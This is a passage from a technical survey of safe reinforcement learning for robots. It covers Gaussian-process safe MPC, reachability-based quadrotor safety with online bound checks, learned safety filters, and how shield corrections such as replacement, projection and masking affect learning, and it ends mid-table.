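| 3.75 m | 4° | 4.5° | 6.5 m |
| 6.5 m | 7° | 7.5° | 7.75 m |
| 7.75 m | 8.5° | 9° | 8.25 m |
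| 8.25 m | 9.5° | 10° | 8.25 m |

The rover is now stuck. If the track peaks at 9.8 degrees a little further on and then flattens out, all of it is safe, but the rover will never reach the flat part because its sensor can't distinguish 9.5 degrees from 10. A more accurate sensor would let it cross the peak, but no sensor would help if the peak were 10.5 degrees, because the only route to the flat part would pass through an unsafe position.

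Unknown dynamics have a similar effect. In the SafeMPC example, a robot on a line could go up to 3.04 metres from the origin without feedback and still plan a return. If new data halve the model's uncertainty to 0.05 metres, a five-step return fits in the safe region, and the robot can go up to 5.03 metres.

Gaps can also separate safe policies. Suppose a motorcycle can safely stay on its side of a ditch or jump the ditch at full speed, but falls in at any lower speed. A learner that changes its policy in small, safe steps will never reach the jump. It might still certify the jump if it learned enough from flat ground about how the motorcycle moves, but the theorems below don't guarantee this. They compare the learner only with safe policies connected, through a continuous series of safe policies, to ones it can already verify.

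### Safe under every possible model

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves both kinds of guarantee for a robot that learns in one continuous run without resets. The method models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and keeps a set of possible models, made up of every function that has stayed within the confidence bounds after every update so far. New data can therefore remove functions from the set but not add any.

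As in SafeMPC, every plan must stay in allowed states and end in the safe region, and here it must do so under every model in the set and every disturbance up to a fixed size. The robot collects data by a new rule. In each round, it looks for a safe plan that, under at least one possible model, passes through a state where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The robot may miss that state, because its true dynamics may differ from the model that predicts it will get there. The proof shows that the robot learns something whether or not it reaches the state. Suppose the model is accurate to within 0.05 metres per step along the whole route, disturbances add at most 0.01 metres per step, and deviations don't grow by themselves. After five steps, the robot can be at most 0.3 metres from where the model predicted. If it is 0.5 metres away, the model must have been off by more than 0.05 metres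 somewhere along the route, so the robot has collected data where its model was poor. If it stays close to the prediction, it passes near the uncertain state and collects data there.

Every round therefore yields at least one informative measurement, and there can be only finitely many of these. The number of rounds is at most the largest n for which

n/(β²γ) ≤ C/ε².

Here ε is the uncertainty above which a measurement counts as informative, and C depends on the noise and the length of the plans. β is the safety factor on the model's uncertainty and γ is the most information the measurements could have provided, as in SafeMPC's bound. Halving ε makes this limit at least four times as large. If deviations grow from step to step, the achievable accuracy also gets exponentially worse as plans get longer.

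### Learning only what the task needs

Exploring everything would waste time on states that don't matter for the task. The team's algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares two values. The optimistic value is the highest reward any plan could earn under any possible model, as long as the plan is safe under that model. The pessimistic value is a reward the robot is sure to earn with a plan that is safe under every possible model. The algorithm stops when the two values are so close that further exploration can't improve the result much. Until then, the robot collects informative data that also serve the task. It always has a plan for returning to the safe region, but it can usually replan from wherever it is without going back.

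The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never violates a constraint, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, and the final policy's reward is close to the best achievable by any connected policy that keeps a small margin from every constraint. Reward here means reward over a fixed planning horizon. The noise sets a lower limit on the margin.

Several assumptions are demanding. As with SafeMPC, someone must supply a bound on the norm of the unknown function. The robot must also be able to travel between any two states in the safe region, whichever possible model is true, and must already have an accurate model of its dynamics there.

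Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs, which limits how much a better algorithm could reduce the data required. For the squared exponential kernel, which suits very smooth functions, this lower bound grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound for their own algorithm grows at the same rate, with larger logarithmic factors. The gap between the two bounds is wider for the rougher functions that Matérn kernels describe.

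The researchers tested SageDynX in simulation on a drone with six state variables, which followed a heart-shaped path in wind, and a car with four, which followed a racetrack. They measured each vehicle's distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have put it, and summed these distances over time. In ten runs per task, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the totals for a controller that never learned and for one that explored before starting the task. They saw no constraint violations. Planning took 32 milliseconds on average for the car, which needed a new action every 60 milliseconds.

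The baseline that explored first did so at random, so one with a better exploration strategy might have come closer to the method's results. The learning problem was also easier than the theorem allows for, because only the weights on known functions had to be learned, with 21 functions for the drone and nine for the car. To check safety, the software tested each plan on only 15 sampled models. The theory requires an extra margin to account for the models that weren't sampled, but the researchers left it out and chose the number of samples by trial and error.

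### How many sampled models are enough

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents SBSRL, a method whose proof accounts for the sampling. Before training, SBSRL draws M complete functions from a Gaussian process. After each episode, it clips any part of a function that lies outside the current confidence bounds. A policy must then meet the safety limit under all M functions.

As with the sampled alternative to SafeMPC's ellipsoids, at least one function must be close to the true dynamics everywhere, here within a distance ζ. For that to hold with probability 1 − δ, the theory requires

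M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

Here p is a lower bound on the chance that a single draw is close enough, d is the number of state variables, B bounds the norm of the model's error, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 1%, SBSRL needs 682 functions for two state variables and about 101,000 for four.

The closest function may still differ from the truth by ζ, so SBSRL also tightens the safety limit by an amount that grows with the square of the episode length. If an episode has 100 steps and each step has a cost of at most 1, the total cost can't exceed 100. With two state variables and a noise level of 0.1, even ζ = 0.0001 tightens the limit for this episode by 14. A smaller ζ tightens the limit less but requires more functions.

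### Exploration as a constraint

Many learners explore because they receive a bonus for visiting uncertain states. If the bonus is too large, they explore places that don't matter, and if it is too small, they stop too early. SBSRL instead requires the total model uncertainty along the predicted trajectory to exceed a threshold. When the policy with the highest expected reward meets this requirement, the robot follows it. When no safe policy can meet it, the model is accurate enough for every safe policy, and training ends.

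SBSRL's safety guarantee, unlike SageDynX's, covers only the expected cost of an episode. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the guarantee holds throughout training, and training ends after finitely many episodes with a policy within a chosen margin of the best of the connected policies. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and at least one policy known from the start to be safe under every model then considered possible. The method also needs someone to reset the robot after each episode.

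In tests on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, with 30 sampled models and five runs each, SBSRL met the safety limit throughout and achieved nearly the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model violated the limit on both tasks, which is good evidence that checking several models matters. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than a method that used its first three or five episodes only for exploration.

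Thirty models are probably too few to meet the proof's requirements. At 99% confidence, each draw would need a 14% chance of being close to the truth everywhere. The theory also doesn't cover the main tests, which drew a new random prediction at each step instead of using complete functions. In a separate comparison, using complete functions drawn before training gave similar rewards and no violations. The exploration threshold was set by hand, and when it was too high, no safe policy could meet it and exploration ended early.

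A version with five neural networks then controlled a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around a pile of tyres to a goal. It began with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 decisions a second. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on the original policy and stayed within its safety limit, which capped the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that relied on the networks' average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The neural version has no formal guarantee.

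### Tighter predictions and slower computation

A robot can also update its model as it works without going out of its way to explore. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, take this approach, and their method is less conservative than SafeMPC. Instead of calculating a new ellipsoid for every step, their controller surrounds the planned path with a region whose shape is fixed in advance and predicts only its size s, which changes at the rate

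ds/dt = −(ρ − L)s + w.

Feedback shrinks deviations at rate ρ, L accounts for how quickly the unknown part of the dynamics can change, and w combines the model's uncertainty with outside disturbances. If ρ − L is 0.5 per second and w stays at 0.1 metres per second, the region never grows beyond 0.2 metres. If L is larger than ρ, the region grows exponentially. Engineers must find a suitable shape and feedback rule beforehand, and the standard calculation may not produce them for some robots.

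The team simulated a quadrotor flying over a hill, where air pushed down by the rotors creates an unknown force near the ground. SafeMPC's predicted region grew so fast that the calculation broke down after about one second. The new method's region stayed bounded over a 7.5-second plan.

Updating the model during flight can also make a previously safe plan fail the safety check, because the new confidence range isn't always inside the old one. If the old range for the force is −0.2 to 0.4 and the new one is 0 to 0.5, the new check includes forces above 0.4, which the old one did not. The controller therefore keeps several versions of the model and uses the overlap of their ranges, here 0 to 0.4. With high probability, this rule provably ensures that a safe plan always remains available and that the planned motion converges to the target.

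Learning during flight brought the quadrotor to its target region 6% faster and reduced the tracking cost by 9%. It also raised the computing time per solver iteration from 51.2 to 89.1 milliseconds. The quadrotor needed a decision every 150 milliseconds and the solver could use up to 50 iterations, so a real quadrotor would need faster code or have to stop the solver early. The modest gain is unsurprising, since the controller learns only from the places its task takes it.

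*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour et al., 2026) avoids long predictions. Its controller checks only that the next step brings the system closer to equilibrium, even with the largest model error it allows for. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, more states pass this check. The tests used a two-variable equation and a set of water tanks, not robots. With one popular family of kernels, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 34% of the time, so the set of states judged safe can expand too far.

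### Slippery ground and unknown objects

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that knows how random its movements are but not which states are safe. The method expands the set of safe states with the same kind of rule as the rover, and adds two conditions for random movement. Every place where the robot might end up when it aims for a new state must be safe, and the robot must be able to return from each one. If the rover sometimes slid a metre too far on ice and 8.25 metres were certified, it could aim no further than 7.25 metres.

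To check that the robot can return to the known safe set, the algorithm keeps a state only if some action might bring the robot closer to that set and cannot take it outside the states still under consideration. It repeats this check until it removes no more states. From any remaining state, the robot may slip many times on the way back, but it will eventually return with probability 1.

This works with finitely many states. The version for continuous motion drops the return condition, so the robot should remain in safe states but may get stuck.

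The method has also been applied to an arm that has to push past bottles that look alike but differ in weight and friction. A state is unsafe if any bottle tilts beyond a set angle. The software learns a separate model for each bottle and describes the arm's position relative to it, so that earlier measurements remain useful after the bottle moves. An action must be safe for every bottle, but the method ignores collisions between bottles. A moved bottle can also block the way back. If the arm gets stuck, the software can reduce its safety margin by 1% at a time, down to a fixed minimum, which raises both the chance of progress and the chance that a bottle tips over.

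## When the model is wrong or missing: a quadrotor in flight and learned safety filters

The proofs so far depend on a robot's errors staying within bounds that somebody chose or estimated from data. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested what happens to a real quadrotor when such a bound is wrong, and whether the quadrotor can detect this in time. They built on 2014 flights by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, described in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*.

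### A game against the worst disturbance

The quadrotor had to learn to control its height without touching the floor or the 2.8-metre-high ceiling. Its state consists of its altitude and vertical speed. The model calculates the quadrotor's acceleration from thrust and gravity and adds an unknown disturbance d, which accounts for every force the model leaves out. At first, the researchers assumed only that d lies between −1.5 and +1.5 m/s².

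Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the disturbance as an opponent that always picks the most harmful value within its bound. This is the same kind of game as the one between the warehouse robot and the forklift, but with continuous states. It also gives each state a number V instead of a label such as "winning". V is the closest the quadrotor will ever come to the floor or ceiling if both sides play as well as possible, and it satisfies

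V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x′) },

where l(x) is the current distance to the floor or ceiling, u is the thrust, and x′ is the state a moment later. A computer can start with V = l on a grid of states and apply the rule until the values stop changing. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name, is the version for continuous time.

Suppose the quadrotor is 1 metre above the floor and falling at 2 m/s, and full thrust would decelerate it at 5 m/s² without a disturbance. The worst disturbance reduces this to 3.5 m/s², so the quadrotor needs 0.57 metres to stop. It gets no closer to the floor than 0.43 metres, so V is 0.43.

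The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. While V is positive, the learner may take any action. When V reaches zero, a safe controller takes over and picks the thrust with the best worst-case outcome, which for a falling quadrotor is full thrust.

The quadrotor never crashed in the first test by Fisac and colleagues, although it started in mid-air with an untrained policy that gave no thrust. It fell until the safe controller caught it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 it was roughly following its target, which switched between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres.

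### Learning the bound from flight data

A wide bound makes the safe set small, so the researchers also let the quadrotor estimate the disturbance. They compared its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and fitted a Gaussian process to the differences. The new bound for each state is the range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability. Calculating a new bound and safe set took about 2 seconds.

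A bound that holds with 95% confidence at each state separately is weaker than the one behind SafeMPC, which must hold at all points at once. Even if the statistical model is right, we should expect the weaker bound to be wrong at about one state in 20.

A wrong bound can be dangerous. In the example above, suppose the learned bound is ±0.15 m/s² but the true disturbance still accelerates the quadrotor downward at 1.5 m/s². The calculated stopping distance is then only 0.41 metres, so the safe controller doesn't take over until the quadrotor is that close to the floor. The quadrotor hits the floor at about 1.1 metres per second, even though the safe controller followed the calculation exactly.

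### Checking the bound in flight

The quadrotor can measure the disturbance at its current state and compare it with the bound. Akametalu and colleagues used this comparison to compute a reliability margin, which is 1 at the centre of the bounded range, 0 at its edge and negative outside. With a bound of ±1.5, a measurement of 1.35 gives a margin of 0.1, the threshold in their tests. If the margin falls to the threshold when V is 0.43, the safe set shrinks to the states where V is at least 0.43, and the safe controller takes over at this new boundary.

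Shrinking the set helps because the safe set is made up of nested sets. For any level α of zero or more, the safe controller can keep the quadrotor in the set of states with V ≥ α. The quadrotor can leave this set only by crossing its boundary, so the bound only has to be correct there. The quadrotor therefore stays safe if the bound holds along the boundary of at least one nested set between its current state and the edge of the original safe set. Retreating early leaves more of these boundaries between the quadrotor and that edge.

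Fisac and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability. Suppose the best estimate of the disturbance is initially 0, with 95% confidence that the true value lies within ±2 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to 1.5 m/s² without changing its uncertainty, the probability that the disturbance lies within the bound falls to 69%. The safe controller takes over when this probability drops below a chosen limit. A stricter version would calculate the probability that the bound holds along a whole boundary, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The team flew the simpler version, which checks only the current state and so offers no guarantee for the whole flight.

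The check made a clear difference on hardware:

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: initial bound ten times smaller than in an earlier flight | two collisions with the ground | retreated to the state it calculated to be safest, then computed a new bound |
| 2017: fan switched on after about 45 seconds | struck the ground repeatedly | stayed out of the airflow near the floor |

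In another flight, a bound learned from only 10 seconds of data was too narrow. The quadrotor measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, and the check kept it away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, a better bound let it fly low again.

Each row of the table compares one plotted flight with another, so the results show that the check can work but not how often. The fan test also favoured the check, because the fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, and the first unusual measurements came while it still had room to climb. A sudden gust 10 centimetres above the floor would leave no time to react. The retreat also relies on values of V from the model that has just proved unreliable, and the theorem no longer applies once a measurement lies outside the bound. Akametalu and colleagues describe the retreat in that case as the system's best effort.

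Every guarantee in this field depends on bounds in the same way. Engineers can monitor some of these bounds directly, by comparing a car's measured braking with the assumed value or tracking the speed of people's hands near a robot arm. SafeMPC's limit on the complexity of the unknown dynamics is harder to check. Measurements outside the predicted range would show that something is wrong, but if they all fall inside it, engineers still learn little about states the robot hasn't visited.

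A robot that detects a violation needs a response planned in advance, such as retreating to a state with more room for error, slowing down, or stopping until it has a new bound.

### Estimating risk instead of calculating it

A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 states for this quadrotor, which has two state variables, but 10³⁴ for a walking robot with 17. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split some large systems into loosely connected parts. If a system can't be split this way, or nobody has a usable model of it, a robot can try to learn which actions are dangerous.

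One way is to train a safety critic, usually a neural network that estimates the future risk of each action. The training works much like Q-learning, but uses violations instead of rewards. An action that immediately causes a violation has a risk of 1. Otherwise, an action's risk is γ times the expected risk at the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. If the braking car from earlier coasts for one step and then brakes fully, it crashes in the third step. With γ = 0.9, coasting therefore has a risk of 0.9² = 0.81, although the first step is harmless.

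The estimate depends on what the robot does afterwards. If a car then drives at random, a first action of −3 m/s² is almost as bad as a crash, because 97% of the possible second actions make a crash unavoidable. The same action is safe if the car then brakes fully. The critic also needs examples of violations, because it can't learn what leads to a violation from data that contains none.

*Recovery RL* (2020) first uses existing data to train a critic to estimate the risk of an action and a recovery policy to avoid violations. While the robot learns its task, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates a proposed action as too risky, and both keep learning from the results. The method resembles Bastani's model predictive shielding, but it relies on the critic's estimate instead of simulating a return to safety, so it has no independent check for errors in the critic.

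### A safety layer that looks one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn much less. Their safety layer predicts only how the next action will change a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, which must stay below a limit C. The prediction is

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where a small neural network calculates g, the effect of each component of the action. If the learner's action a would exceed the limit, the layer replaces it with the closest action that wouldn't:

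a* = a − λg, with λ = (g·a + c − C)/(g·g).

Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.1 metres away, so c = −0.3 and C = −0.1. The learner proposes moving at 1 metre per second towards the wall and 0.5 metres per second along it. If each step lasts 0.4 seconds, g is (0.4, 0) and λ is 1.25. The layer halves the speed towards the wall and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot ends the step exactly 0.1 metres away. The formula takes almost no computing time, but it assumes that at most one limit matters at a time.

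Looking one step ahead is enough when the robot sets its velocity directly, as here, but not when it has momentum. The one-kilogram cart described earlier needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. With the same 0.1-metre limit and 0.1-second steps, the layer would not intervene until the cart was about 0.25 metres from the wall, much too late to stop it.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. They restrict the method to systems where one or a few actions can restore safety, and they set the limits short of the real boundary to leave a margin. A margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1 worked for a simulated spaceship that controlled its thrust. For the cart, the margin would have to cover the whole stopping distance at top speed, which would keep a slow cart farther from the wall than necessary.

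The team tested the layer on two spaceship tasks and two ball tasks, with ten runs each. They alternated training and evaluation episodes, and no evaluation episode had a violation. When they instead penalized the agent for getting near the walls, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every margin they tried.

However, the layer had already learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes ended when the robot broke a limit. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would set a conservative limit and have an existing controller take over when the machine reached it. This makes data collection safer only if such a controller exists and can recover from the state the random actions have left the machine in.

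They also found that varied data mattered more to the filter than the model's accuracy on the data it had. When each episode repeated a single random action, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the layer protected the robot less well.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, called Dyna-SAuR, looks much further ahead. It first trains seven neural networks to predict the robot's motion. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are sparse. Dyna-SAuR then trains a safety filter entirely inside this learned model. A simulated robot fails if it breaks a constraint or enters a region where the model is too uncertain.

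The filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and permits those on one side. To set the boundary, it chooses a vector u of length between 0 and 1. The direction of u sets which side is permitted, and its length sets how much the filter rules out. For a cart with forces from −1 to 1, u = 0.25 permits forces above −0.5, while u = 0.75 permits only forces above 0.5. If the learner's action is on the wrong side, the filter moves it to the nearest permitted one. A small penalty on the length of u discourages unnecessary restrictions.

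For each step without a failure, the filter earns 1 point, and a failure costs 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points at γ = 0.99. If Q is the expected discounted total, the expected number of steps before a failure is at least

log_γ[(1 − Q(1 − γ))/2].

A value of 90 therefore means at least 298 steps on average, and a value of 0 means at least 69. The formula describes the learned model, so it applies to the real robot only as far as that model is accurate.

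The robot then learns its task with the filter on. After 40,000 steps, Dyna-SAuR retrains the model on the new data, which usually enlarges the region where the networks agree. It then trains a less restrictive filter.

The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart-pole that had to reach a goal near the end of its track, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors. The walker was not allowed to jump too high. Once it is in the air, no action can prevent a violation, so a filter that looks one step ahead would act too late. In ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once per run. It earned at least as much reward as the two other safe methods, but less than a method with no protection.

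These counts leave out the initial data. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on the walker, all collected without safety constraints. At 50 decisions a second, 4 million steps would take a real robot 22 hours. The comparison is fair because the other methods received the same number of steps before the counting began, but it doesn't show that a walker could learn safely from scratch. The filter needs so much data because in many states it permits at least half of the action space, and the model has to be accurate for all those actions. Performance on the walker was good early on but then stopped improving, and the researchers name exploration in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation.

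### A learned filter with a certificate

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter but learn its constraints. Their filter solves

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy, subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0,

where x is the current state and y is a short sequence of planned actions. P and q make the first planned action stay close to the learner's. In the original filter, engineers derive H, W and b from a model of the robot. Here, reinforcement learning adjusts them, with penalties for violations and for unnecessary corrections. The filter runs only about ten rounds of a solver, and for a cart-pole it needs about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations than the original.

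Because the filter is still an optimisation problem, a computer can check it after training by searching for a counterexample, which is a state in the chosen safe set and a proposed action for which the filter's output would take the robot out of the set. If none exists, a robot that starts in the set stays there, by induction. An exact search is hard, so Yin and colleagues propose a relaxed problem that is easier to solve. Any filter it certifies is safe, though it may fail to certify some safe filters.

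Suppose a model assumes that a robot at position x on a line moves by exactly the commanded distance u, and the robot must stay between −1 and 1. A filter that keeps x + u between −0.9 and 0.9 is certified safe under this model, with a margin of 0.1. But if the real motor moves the robot 20% further than commanded, a permitted move of 0.9 from the origin takes it to 1.08, so the certificate doesn't guarantee this robot's safety.

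The filter learns without a model, but certifying it requires a known linear model without disturbances. The theorem also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, rather than stopping after ten rounds. The paper reports violation rates from its experiments, but not whether any trained filter passed the certification test.

In those experiments, a noisy controller tried to balance a simulated cart-pole, with 100 episodes per setting. The table shows the share of steps that violated a constraint.

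| Filter | Noise 1 | Noise 5 | Noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.67% | 85.31% |
| Original predictive filter | 0% | 0% | no solution found |
| Ordinary neural network | 0% | 7.37% | 9.56% |
| Learned constraints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original filter was at a disadvantage because it used a linear approximation, while the simulated cart-pole was nonlinear. The comparison also recorded a failure when the solver failed, although such filters can fall back on an earlier plan. The result for learned constraints is strong, but with 100 episodes, the 95% confidence bound still allows violations in up to 3% of episodes.

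All these figures are for filters that had finished training, and Yin and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred during training. Their method suits a robot with a good simulator, which weakens the advantage of not needing a model.

### How far to trust a learned filter

The walker is the best argument for learning a filter. Grid-based reachability can't handle its 17 state variables, and it would be difficult to write down a safe region for a machine whose feet keep striking the ground. Dyna-SAuR needed only a definition of failure and a large dataset, and it prevented most of the failures that occurred with other learners.

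The main argument against learned safety filters is that they are least reliable where they have no data, and exploration deliberately takes the system there. The ordinary neural network in the last table failed more often as the noise grew, which fits this argument, although stronger noise also makes the task harder. Learned shields for finite models had a similar weakness when they relied on best estimates from small samples.

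Dyna-SAuR keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions until data from their edges make them familiar. In a cart-pole test, the error of a single prediction was below 0.01 wherever the method judged its model reliable, and the model was also accurate over a considerably larger region. But the test covered only two slices of a four-variable system. The method also relies on disagreement among seven networks to detect unreliable predictions, and they could all agree on a wrong prediction.

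Checking whether the networks agree also can't detect a change in the world after training, such as somebody switching on a fan. Adding the quadrotor's check to a learned filter could detect such a change, but the response would be slower. The quadrotor computed a new safe set in 2 seconds, whereas training a new filter took about 40 minutes for the cart-pole and 7 hours for the walker.

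## How correcting actions changes what the robot learns

A shield changes some of the robot's actions, whether engineers calculate the shield or train it, so the method of correction affects which actions the robot tries and what it learns from them. To isolate the effect of the correction, Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks with the same set of safe states.

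### Three corrections for the braking car

The braking car described earlier can choose any acceleration from −5 to +2 m/s², but only values of about −2.85 or lower let it stop before the obstacle. Suppose the learner proposes 0, which means coasting.

Replacement executes

a′ = a if a is safe, and a′ = ψ(s) otherwise,

where a is the proposed action and ψ(s) is a safe action that doesn't depend on the proposal. It can be the backup controller's action, here −5, or a random choice among the safe actions.

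Projection executes the safe action b that minimises the distance |a − b|, which is −2.85.

Masking restricts the choice in advance. If the learner picks from a list, the shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. For example, suppose a policy turns left with probability 50%, goes straight with 30% and turns right with 20%. If turning left is unsafe, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues compress the full range A into the safe range S:

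a′ = min S + (a − min A) · (max S − min S)/(max A − min A).

Zero lies five sevenths of the way from −5 to +2, so the car executes −3.46, which lies five sevenths of the way from −5 to −2.85. Krasowski and colleagues define this method only for box-shaped ranges with the same centre. The car's ranges have different centres, but the formula still gives a safe action here.

| Correction | Executed action (m/s²) | Distance to spare afterwards | Share of next actions that are safe |
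|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −5 | 2 m | 41% |
| Masking by rescaling | −3.46 | 0.6 m | 12% |
| Projection | −2.85 | 0 m | only full braking |

Projection replaces an unsafe proposed action with the closest safe one, but this leaves the car almost no safe actions to choose from at the next step. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point some way inside the safe set rather than on its edge.

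The corrections also produce different mixtures of actions. Suppose the proposals follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly all of them are unsafe. Projection turns almost every one into −2.85, and full braking turns them into −5, so under either method the learner gets data on only one action. Random replacement spreads the actions evenly from −5 to −2.85, which helps exploration but discards what the policy has learned. Rescaling keeps the bell curve but centers it at −3.46 and narrows it to a standard deviation of 0.15. It also changes proposals that were already safe, turning −4 into −4.69.

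### What to record after a correction

A learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After a correction, engineers have to decide which action to store. With projection, the coasting example gives these options:

| Method of recording | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0 | reward received |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0 | reward received minus a penalty |
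| Executed action | −2.85 | reward received |
| Both | 0 and −2.85, as two entries | with the penalty for 0, without it for −2.85 |

Whether it is better to train on the proposed action or the executed one depends on the algorithm. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, so they can use the executed action. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the current policy chose every action they learn from. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore require on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action.

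In the basic on-policy method, a stored action a shifts the centre μ of the policy's bell curve in proportion to (a − μ)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. If μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, the magnitude of this factor is about 2 for a typical proposal and 11.4 for an action of −2.85. The policy would almost never choose −2.85, yet that action has nearly six times the usual influence.

### The benchmark results

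Krasowski and colleagues tested the corrections on the same pendulum and quadrotor tasks, using the same five algorithms, that they had used for their unprotected learners. The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane, had six state variables, and had to hover at a target despite random disturbances.

No shielded learner violated a safety constraint. The table gives the quadrotor results after training, averaged over the five algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, and replacement means choosing a random safe action.

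| Method of recording | Replacement: reward | Replacement: steps corrected | Projection: reward | Projection: steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.18 | 8% | −0.24 | 37% |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.16 | 6% | −0.21 | 24% |
| Executed action | −0.25 | 36% | −0.27 | 44% |
| Both | −0.24 | 17% | −0.24 | 30% |

Replacement did at least as well as projection in every row, and the penalty improved both. The poor results from storing the executed action come mainly from PPO. With replacement, the shield still corrected more than 80% of the steps of both PPO versions after training. For TD3 and SAC, storing the executed action made almost no difference to the reward, as expected for off-policy algorithms.

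Among shielded learners that stored the proposed action without a penalty, masking gave TD3 its best reward (−0.16) and continuous PPO its worst (−0.43).

On the easier pendulum task, most combinations ended with similar rewards and hardly any corrections. The clearest exception was PPO with projection and the executed action, where the shield still corrected 76% of steps after training in the continuous version and 28% in the discrete version.

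Krasowski and colleagues recommend combining action replacement with a penalty. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable controller for it, partly because small rounding errors at the edge of the safe set can leave the solver without a solution. This advice is based on two tasks in which the goal lies well inside the safe set, so performance and safety seldom conflict. The best replacement is also unclear. Random safe actions earned higher average rewards than the backup controller on the quadrotor, but the paper also cites a study of energy systems that found the opposite.

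### When many proposals lead to the same action

For the car, projection turns every proposal from −2.85 to +2 into the same action, with the same reward and next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. A learner that proposes coasting gets no indication that gentle braking would be closer to a safe action.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building projection into training. One treats the projection as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The other makes it the last layer of the policy network, so that the algorithm accounts for the projection when it calculates how to improve the policy. They prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. For algorithms such as A2C, which draw actions at random and estimate the value of states but not of actions,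 the training updates are also identical.

The two approaches differ for TD3, whose policy gives a single action for each state. TD3 trains a critic, a network that estimates the total reward q of each action, and shifts the policy in the direction that increases q. If the shield is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the same value to every proposal from −2.85 to +2, so neither direction increases q within that range.

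If the shield is part of the policy, the algorithm uses the chain rule:

dq/da = (dq/da′) · (da′/da).

The executed action a′ stays at −2.85 when the proposal a changes slightly, so da′/da is zero and the policy does not change, even if the critic correctly estimates that −4 would be better. When actions have more than one dimension, the gradient may disappear in only some directions. For example, if a shield limits a robot's speed towards a wall, the robot can still learn how fast to move along the wall. In a corner where two limits apply at once, it may learn nothing about either direction.

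Aliasing, where the shield corrects different actions to the same safe action, does less harm when the shield is treated as part of the environment. A trained critic is never perfectly flat across those actions, and its errors may leave a useful slope. When training instead differentiates through the shield, the chain rule makes the gradient across those actions exactly zero.

### Penalties that restore the signal

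When the shield is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w(a − a′)² from the reward, where a is the proposed action, a′ is the corrected action and w is a chosen weight. With w = 1, the car loses 8.1 points for proposing to coast but only 3.4 for proposing −1. The critic's value estimates now rise towards the safe actions.

When the shield is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't remove the zero in the chain rule, but engineers can add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This penalty covers only the current correction, so it falls to zero once the proposal reaches −2.85. However, a car that brakes at −2.85 will need another correction at the next step unless it then brakes fully. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties, which can move the policy further inside the safe set.

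They tested these remedies in simulation, with seven training runs per setting. The table shows average returns for TD3 (higher is better), using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy.

| Task | Shield in environment | With reward penalty | Shield in policy | With direct penalty | With second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
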